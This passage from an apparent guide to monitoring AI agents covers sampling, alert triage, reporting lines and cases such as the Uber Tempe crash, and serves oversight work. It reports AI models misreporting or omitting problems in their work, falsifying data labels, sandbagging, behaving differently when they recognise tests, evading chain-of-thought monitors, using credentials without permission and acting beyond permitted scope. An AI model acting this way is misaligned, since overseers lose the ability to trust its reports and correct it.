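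Such errors were common in ordinary use until recently, and may still be. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI found in December 2025 that 6.2 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to a set of real user requests contained at least one error, compared with 8.8 per cent for the previous model. The true figures could be higher, because other AI models checked the answers and may have had the same misconceptions.

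For a safety monitor, false reports about the agent's own work matter most. OpenAI ran two tests for these. The first used coding tasks chosen because they were likely to produce misleading reports, and counted false claims about completed actions, available tools, checks and continuing background work. The second used a task that would normally require a search, but with a broken search tool, and counted the final messages that did not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra in the first test and left out the search problem ten times as often in the second. OpenAI omitted the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users receive false reports.

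The next release partly reversed this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the two models' system card, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because the monitor has no sentence to check. The monitor can start from the logs instead. If the agent's database tool returned six error messages overnight and the morning summary mentions none, someone should ask about them.

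### Decline when conditions change

A system that worked well when an organisation adopted it can get worse without anyone touching it. Suppose the kitchen shop starts selling through an online marketplace that uses a different format for order numbers. The agent mishandles 30 per cent of refunds for marketplace orders and 1 per cent of all others. In January the marketplace accounts for 5 per cent of refunds, and the overall error rate is

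0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0245, or about 2.5 per cent

By December the marketplace accounts for 40 per cent of refunds, and the error rate is

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.126, or about 12.6 per cent

The agent's errors have become five times as common, although its model, instructions and tools are the same as in January. The checklist item about unreviewed changes would never have triggered.

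A monitor reading one email at a time would not see the decline. Two kinds of measurement could reveal it. The first compares a regular set of decisions with the correct answers. This measures the error rate directly but slowly, because a customer who wrongly loses a refund might not complain for weeks. The second tracks the system's inputs. The share of emails with an unfamiliar order number would start to rise almost at once, and they are easy to count. But the agent might handle the new format well, so a change in the inputs is a better reason to check a batch of cases than to halt the agent.

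Changing conditions also affect measurements of the models themselves. OpenAI tracks how often its models reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. In coding tasks from its own staff, the rate was higher than in an earlier measurement for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI attributed the difference to a change in the conversations. A monitor who sees such a rate rise has to find out whether the model, the work, or both have changed.

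### Harm visible only across many cases

Michigan's automated system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, MIDAS, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Raji and colleagues recount that one of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him of the charges.

The evidence that the system was broken was the proportion of accusations that proved false when somebody checked them. An official who looked at one of these files would have seen an accusation that might be true. Finding that it was false would not have settled the matter, because even a good fraud detector makes some mistakes.

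Some harms exist only as a difference between groups. Raji and colleagues also mention a hospital resource-allocation algorithm whose errors mostly affected Black and lower-income patients, a pattern that no single patient's record could show.

The monitor needs enough cases to distinguish a pattern from chance. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent of customers who write fluent English and 6 per cent of those who don't. In 50 cases from each group, the monitor should expect about one wrong refusal in the first group and three in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 500 cases from each, the expected numbers are 10 and 30. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is then

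√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.012

The difference of 0.04 is more than three times as large, which is strong enough evidence to act on. But to make this comparison, the shop needs to know which customers are in each group, and its records may not show that.

Serious behaviour is also hard to see when it is rare. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's automated monitor gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 or above, or one in about 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or one in about 740. A person who read 50 of Astra's tasks a day would come across one of these cases roughly once a month. The cases were easy to recognise once somebody found them. In one, Astra was asked by a user to investigate duplicate notifications and used a service's secret credential to read messages without asking for permission.

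### Behaviour that differs under test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it harder to learn about a model by testing it. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model says in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. The figures below are from OpenAI's system card for Astra and include results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

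| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding tasks inside OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| Re-runs of those tasks with simulated tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Re-runs of those tasks with simulated tools | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
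| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The first row is a baseline. Those tasks were real work, so models that thought they were being tested were generally mistaken. The much higher figures in Apollo's tests suggest that Astra was noticing something about the tests.

Apollo tested models in situations where a model might deceive its users or sabotage their work. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given how often Astra recognised the tests.

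A simple formula shows why. If a model recognises a share *a* of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose an agent deletes data without permission in 2 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent. If a newer version recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1 per cent, although the agent is just as dangerous in real work.

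OpenAI tried to correct for this in its simulation of coding tasks by looking only at cases in which neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the correction can't remove cases in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi believes that Astra does this, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor.

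Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra went after targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the results would be weaker evidence about real deployments. AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. So if an agent working on a real database writes that the database is probably fake, a monitor should treat that as a hazard.

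Researchers disagree about how much to worry. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said in an open statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply beyond the settings tested. He also said there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

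A safety monitor has an advantage here over a pre-release evaluator because it watches real work, with emails from real customers, so there is no simulation for the agent to detect. But an agent may still react to being watched. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could lead it to write disproportionately less.

### Deliberate underperformance

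A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs worse than it can. This matters most when the results will affect a safety decision. For example, a model that hides its ability to find security flaws may be deployed with fewer restrictions than it should have. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether skilled investigators could identify models trained to underperform. The researchers came from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm the hidden ability, the password had to raise the model's score on at least one test by at least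 10 percentage points. The other three models performed normally but could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages.

A blue team of similar size then had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three normal models. A monitor who acted on these findings would have stopped three normal models and left a sandbagging one running.

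In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance and helped the team identify the one they had missed. But it also sometimes improved the normal models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

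For the short term, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers give a model some extra training on the relevant tasks before measuring its ability, whether or not they suspect it of sandbagging. This could remove sandbagging in some cases where nobody can diagnose it. A monitor in an organisation that uses someone else's model usually cannot do this.

The red team made the exercise deliberately hard by training underperformance directly into the models, which ruled out catching it through the chain of thought. A model that reasoned about whether to underperform could be easier to catch, or harder if it also adapted to the investigation. In an earlier trial with simpler models, reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected. One blue team and ten models across both games are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the results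 show that capable people can spend several weeks of combined working time looking for this problem and get it badly wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model Astra could sandbag without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to commit certain acts of sabotage. These tests measured what the model could do when told to. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

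### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought might reveal intentions that its actions do not. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that models which reason in human language give monitors an unusual opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. They recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile.

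One way to measure the fragility is to test whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. A tester may, for instance, ask it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A low score is good for monitors. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model, told not to write "XOR", wrote that it had broken the rule and then used the word four more times. OpenAI considered these results encouraging.

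They did not last the year. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later scores for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The rate at which models followed such instructions rose sharply, from 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. These scores aren't directly comparable with the one for GPT-5.4 because the reasoning lengths differ.

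When it released Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI stated that the model's monitorability had decreased. The tests behind this statement had Astra perform a task while a second model, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, for example, the monitor had to judge whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

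g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

This measure accounts for false alarms, which the chain of probabilities for a monitor's success leaves out, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The blue team in the first phase of the sandbagging exercise would also have scored zero (½ × 0 = 0).

OpenAI varied what the monitor could see besides the task itself:

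| Monitor sees | Score for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, or almost none. But longer reasoning did not always help. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion, so a monitor reading it would have seen ordinary medical reasoning.

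The better score for actions also needs careful interpretation. In some tests, Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them. In another, it tried just as hard to hide a leak of confidential figures, but scored better because it was worse at hiding it. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better overall than those limited to actions. OpenAI expects that actions alone would be enough to flag many highly destructive acts, so the loss is greatest for subtle misbehaviour, where an honest mistake and a deliberate one look the same.

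A monitor should also treat incriminating and innocent reasoning differently. If an agent writes that it will delete a table and conceal the deletion, that is strong evidence of wrongdoing and the monitor should act. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well, and it gets weaker as models do more without writing anything down. Astra can complete far more tasks with no written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI's tests suggested that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold.

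The trend may continue. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined two indicators: a model's ability to work without written reasoning and its control over the reasoning it does write. Common ways of improving models can raise both. The researchers called the indicators imperfect but expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. By then, OpenAI had also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

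Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped Transformers, which pass data through the same parts of a model several times so that it can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But its November study found that some design changes make a model better at working without written reasoning, so the experts' concern about future models is reasonable.

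The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. Suppose the refund agent approves half of all doubtful claims. A monitor then has one bit of uncertainty about each of these decisions before it reads the agent's reasoning. I is 1 bit if the reasoning always makes the decision clear and 0 if the reasoning is empty.

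The researchers tried the method on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and monitoring improved for all three. They have not shown that it would work on a model like Astra. A monitor can also predict from a chain of thought what an agent will do without learning why, which it needs to know when looking for concealed aims.

### What the records can show

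The main reply to the visibility objection is that AI systems leave better records than physical work does. In the Rochester roofing case, the evidence included photographs that an inspector took because he happened to drive past. An agent's transcript can be a complete record of its work. A monitor can search thousands of transcripts for the same fault and rerun an old task to see what a different model would do.

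This reply is strongest for fluent errors and for harms that appear only across many cases, provided the organisation keeps independent records to compare. It also holds for investigations after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he wrote that the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

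OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks by replaying past tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. This let the company compare the two models on exactly the same work before releasing the newer one. A roofing company can't compare two crews this way, because they can't both do the same repair.

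But replays are imperfect copies of the original events. OpenAI could use only tasks whose conversation and file state it could recover. When another model had to choose between a replay of Astra and the original, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra also mentioned being in a test far more often in the replays than models had in the original work.

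The reply is weakest when a model conceals its aims. A complete transcript of a sandbagging model shows poor answers, and rerunning the task may produce more of them. A record also helps prevent harm only if a person or system reads it while there is still time to act.

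## Watching more activity than people can read

On a busy day the kitchen shop's refund agent might handle 2,000 conversations. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 167 hours, or 21 people working a full day, and the shop bought the agent to avoid needing those people. The monitor therefore has to choose which conversations to read, and it will miss failures in the rest, even those that are clear from the transcript.

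### Reading a random sample

Let p be the share of transcripts that contain a failure. A transcript chosen at random is free of failures with probability 1 − p. If the monitor reads n of them from a much larger collection, the chance that all n are free of failures is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one bad transcript) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, someone who reads 1,000 at random has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10 per cent, of finding a bad one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent means reading about 30,000 transcripts, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

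| Share of bad transcripts | Chance of finding one in 1,000 | Number to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |

The last column is roughly 3/p. Similarly, if the monitor reads n transcripts and finds no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 transcripts, that limit is about 3 in 1,000, so at 2,000 conversations a day the agent could still be mishandling six of them.

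These figures apply only if the monitor recognises every failure in the transcripts they read. A monitor who recognises only half the failures needs to read twice as many transcripts.

The formula does not include the total number of transcripts, so a shop with 2,000 conversations a day and a bank with two million need the same sample to discover a fault of the same frequency. Sampling can therefore reveal a common fault with little reading, but it is a poor way to catch particular cases. Someone who reads 1,000 transcripts out of a million will see, on average, one in a thousand of the harmful ones. That may be enough for wrong refunds, which the shop can correct once it knows about the fault, but it is not enough for an agent that could delete the only copy of a database.

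### Choosing where to look

Targeted sampling means reading more of the transcripts in which failures seem likely. The failure rate in a chosen group is

p × (share of all failures in the group) / (share of all transcripts in the group)

Suppose refunds over $150 make up 2 per cent of the agent's conversations but account for 80 per cent of its failures. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate in this group is 0.0001 × 0.80 / 0.02 = 0.004, forty times as high. Reading 1,000 transcripts from this group gives a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 10 per cent for 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from all conversations.

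The gain depends on how well the monitor guesses where failures occur. If the large refunds account for only 1 per cent of failures, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the monitor would have done better to choose at random. This could easily happen after the model changes.

If the monitor reads a mixed sample of 900 large refunds and 100 random conversations instead of 1,000 large refunds, the chance of finding a failure among the large refunds drops only from 98 to 97 per cent. The random conversations give an unbiased, though rough, estimate of the overall failure rate, and they might reveal a kind of failure that the monitor was not looking for.

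### Too many alerts

Software can check every action, but then people have to deal with its alerts. Take a company whose agents perform a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises

10 × 0.90 = 9 real alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than one in a hundred of the 1,009 alerts flags a harmful action. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 84 hours, and reviewers would still miss one harmful action that raises no alert.

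This is a good detector, since its alerts have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.001 = 900, ten times that of a refund that conflicts with the order database. But only one action in 100,000 is harmful, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

If the company employs two reviewers, they can read 192 alerts in an eight-hour day. If they pick alerts at random, they will read, on average, fewer than two of the nine real ones. The company would then notice about 17 per cent of harmful actions, although its detector flags 90 per cent of them.

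Reducing false alarms helps most. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would cut the review to about nine hours a day. A slower, more careful second detector that checks only the first detector's alerts could have a similar effect. If it passes on 90 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones, reviewers receive about 58 alerts a day, which take less than five hours to review. But the company would miss roughly one more harmful action a day.

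False alarms may also share a cause. If a nightly backup sets off 600 of them, one exception for the backup removes them all. That exception also stops alerts about harmful actions that resemble the backup, so the monitor should keep a list of such exceptions.

### Human attention and the Tempe crash

A reviewer who has closed a hundred false alerts in a row may not read the next one carefully. Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors, research on highly automated vehicles shows that even fairly short spells of monitoring reduce vigilance, slow people's responses and make collisions more likely.

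On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The employee was doing a safety monitor's job, though the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, calls her the vehicle operator.

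The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to make an emergency stop if braking could only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the monitor to intervene. The monitor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

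The monitor had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance. This experience may have made her less careful. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found such complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It is weaker in simple tasks. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

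Improving an AI system can therefore help less than it seems to. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 100 serious errors a month and its monitor catches 90 per cent, so ten get through. If a better model makes only 20 errors but the monitor becomes less attentive and catches 60 per cent, eight get through, and most of the benefit of the safer system is lost.

Uber's decisions made the job harder. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining monitor had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

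A camera in the car recorded the monitor, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 people who had broken the rule against using phones.

Random sampling would have suited this problem because the monitor spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. A supervisor who examined ten random moments from the video would have had about a 98 per cent chance, or 1 − (2/3)^10, of seeing her look down at least once. A single glance might have been at the tablet, but a longer clip would probably have shown which device she was looking at.

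The NTSB named the monitor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert finds this division surprising because the board accepted the evidence about how badly people monitor automation. The objection is a good one in Uber's case, because a company that relies on sustained attention should expect it to lapse. It excuses the monitor less, because she streamed the show for the entire trip rather than simply losing concentration.

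Uber's monitors had a mixed record. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor. In one, a monitor took control to avoid a head-on collision, but the car still hit something.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The driver's only tasks were to watch the road and take over when necessary, and a new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. A company could similarly record how long each AI alert stays open, to catch reviewers who close alerts too quickly to have read them, such as forty in ten minutes.

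### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* described the monitors' role as unclear. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, they kept a finger on a button that would stop the car. Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat in September, when the cars began to use highways, so that they could also steer and brake.

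Even a monitor inside the car could not prevent every mistake. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped on a street and would not move. The monitor, who was there mainly to guard against software errors, asked Tesla's remote staff for help. According to Samaa TV's account of the crash report, a human operator then took control remotely, steered left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence.

It is hard to tell how many crashes the monitors prevented. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026, or about one per 57,000 miles on an estimated mileage, nearly all with a monitor aboard. Electrek calculated that Waymo, a rival service, had one crash per 98,600 miles without any monitor in the car. But Tesla would not publish how often its monitors intervened, and the observed crash rate depends on two unknowns:

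observed rate = rate without monitors × (1 − share of crashes that monitors prevent)

If the monitors prevented no crashes, the cars would have crashed once per 57,000 miles without them. If they prevented 80 per cent of crashes, the cars would have crashed once per 11,400 miles without them. The published crash rate is consistent with both possibilities, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether Tesla was ready to remove its monitors.

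Tesla gradually removed the human monitors from its robotaxis. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that the first paying passengers rode without a monitor in January 2026, while other cars in the fleet still carried one. Observers saw a second car following, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reports that only about four cars in Austin seemed to be running without monitors in March. By August, rides without monitors were normal there. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) cites crowdsourced data on 170 rides over two weeks, none of which had a monitor aboard.

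Tesla then published its own safety figures, which TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) summarises. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, its cars drove 3.1 million miles without a driver and injured nobody. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 crashes with injuries over the same distance. If that estimate is fair, cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a chance of e^(−9.1), or about 1 in 9,000, of causing no such crashes. The cars also hit no pedestrians or cyclists, but Tesla estimated that human drivers would have hit only a little over half a person on average. Human drivers would therefore have hit nobody more than half the time, so this result is very little evidence of how safe the cars are around pedestrians and cyclists.

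The figures and the comparison are Tesla's own. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues from federal reports that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. It also counts five interventions by remote operators. Both accounts could be accurate, because minor crashes can increase without anyone getting hurt.

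Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas by mid-November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Not all of them were carrying passengers, but putting a monitor in each one day and night would take more than 6,000 full-time employees. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver, Tesla has to pay for a person in each car.

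### AI systems as first-line watchers

An organisation can also have one AI system read the transcripts of another and send the suspicious ones to people. OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 this way to monitor the coding agents its staff use. In standard deployments, according to IT Brief UK, the model receives the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, actions and tool results. People see only the conversations that appear problematic, which also limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

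The watcher reviews each conversation within 30 minutes of its end and grades the severity of anything it finds. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams then investigate. The agent has already acted by then, so the review can limit the damage but cannot prevent the first harmful action. OpenAI plans to have the watcher check actions before the agent takes them.

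According to AINews, the watcher read tens of millions of records of agents' work in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can examine properly. The reviews also led to fixes. In one case, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the flagged behaviour, and rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent.

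A low number of alerts does not show how many harmful actions the watcher missed. OpenAI's main evidence on this is that the watcher flagged every interaction that employees had reported through formal channels, and others they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, which may also be what a model finds most easily. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were 20 and the watcher caught them all, it could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such cases, at 95 per cent confidence.

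Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but out of 20 million records, that could still leave up to 20,000 unread. The unread traffic came mainly from custom-built or local setups, so it may have differed from the rest.

The watcher may also miss the agent's mistakes, because models trained on similar text may have learned the same errors. If a customer sends the refund agent a convincing forged courier receipt, a watcher built on the same model may also accept it as proof that the goods are on their way back.

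Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's failures come from such shared misconceptions. The watcher catches 20 per cent of these and 95 per cent of the others. The shop could add a second copy of the watcher, or a simple check against warehouse records that catches only half of each kind. Assume the two copies miss the same failures from shared misconceptions but miss other failures independently, and that the warehouse check errs independently of the watcher.

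| Arrangement | Ordinary failures caught | Shared misconceptions caught | All failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI watcher | 95% | 20% | 72.5% |
| Two copies of the watcher | 99.75% | 20% | 75.8% |
| One watcher and the warehouse check | 97.5% | 60% | 86.3% |

The warehouse check is much less accurate than the second copy, but it adds more because it uses different evidence. A monitor from another developer might also help, though less if that developer trained it on much the same text.

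People can also become complacent about the detector. If its alerts are usually right, reviewers may stop questioning the transcripts it cleared. Reading a random sample of those transcripts is useful for finding common faults but impractical for finding rare ones. In the company with a million actions a day, the detector clears nearly a million, one of which is harmful. A reviewer would have to read about three million cleared actions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one.

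Planted test cases, like the dummy refunds that test the shop's monitor, measure the miss rate with far less work. If the company adds 59 harmless imitations of harmful actions to the records and the watcher flags them all, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the watcher misses fewer than 5 per cent of cases like those. Someone who did not build the watcher should create the imitations, and some should be based on real incidents, because people who invent test cases tend to think of failures they already know how to detect.

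## The reporting line

A monitor who finds a hazard can rarely correct its cause. At the kitchen shop, the monitor can cut off the refund agent's network access, but the operators have to change the agent's instructions, and the finance manager decides whether to warn customers. The reporting line determines who hears about the hazard, how soon they must respond, and what happens if they don't.

### A sample report

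One item on the refund checklist is a connection to an address off the approved list. An invented report on such a connection might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | At 02:14 the refund agent sent two requests to an outside address that is not on the approved list |
| Evidence | Two entries in the network log; transcript of the conversation the agent was handling |
| Not known | What the requests contained; whether the agent has used this address before |
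| Possible harm | Exposure of names and addresses of 340 customers whose orders the agent opened tonight |
| Done so far | The monitor cut the agent's network access at 02:21; refunds are waiting |
| Recommendation | Keep access off until the operators establish what the agent sent |
| Who must answer | The operator on call, in writing, by 02:51; copy to the finance manager |
| If nobody answers | Access stays off, and the monitor phones the finance manager |

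In the report, the monitor separates what it saw from what it suspects, and asks for the contents of the two requests. An operator may reply that a courier company has moved its tracking page to a new address. That could well be true, and the contents would show whether it is.

In the last row, if the recipient doesn't respond, the agent stays disconnected and the report goes to someone else. Otherwise, a busy recipient could reject a report by not reading it.

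For losses that build up steadily, a simple formula gives the deadline:

time limit = loss the organisation can bear / rate of loss

The refund agent can pay out $2,000 an hour before its checklist calls for a halt. If the shop can bear a loss of $1,000, someone must deal with a report of faulty payments within 30 minutes. This calculation does not work for leaked data, because the whole loss may happen at once, so the monitor cuts the connection first and the deadline only limits how long customers wait for their refunds.

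A larger organisation needs more steps. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI company that learns from journalists that people are using its model to destabilise a small country. The manager of the monitoring team takes the matter to the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting. The team follows the company's existing plan for this kind of misuse and limits how many requests customers can make per hour, exempting approved customers such as emergency services. It then informs the other customers, government agencies and other developers. Everyone in the example answers promptly, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that real companies may have too much data to review and may hesitate to restrict a product that earns them money.

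### Who should receive it

Operators can usually fix a fault fastest. They know which recent change might have caused it, and they can tell a courier's new address from a strange one. The same knowledge also makes it easy for them to explain a warning away, especially if they made the change themselves or have seen ten similar warnings turn out to be false alarms.

Senior managers can pay for extra staff, postpone a release or settle a dispute between two teams. But they have often promised somebody the release date, and they may know the system only through summaries written by its operators.

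A board or an outside body has less to lose from a delay, but it also knows less about the system and may not meet for weeks. If the shop's owner chairs a board that meets every quarter, it makes sense for the monitor to tell the board that managers have ignored three warnings about the same fault, but the board can't respond in time to a connection at two in the morning.

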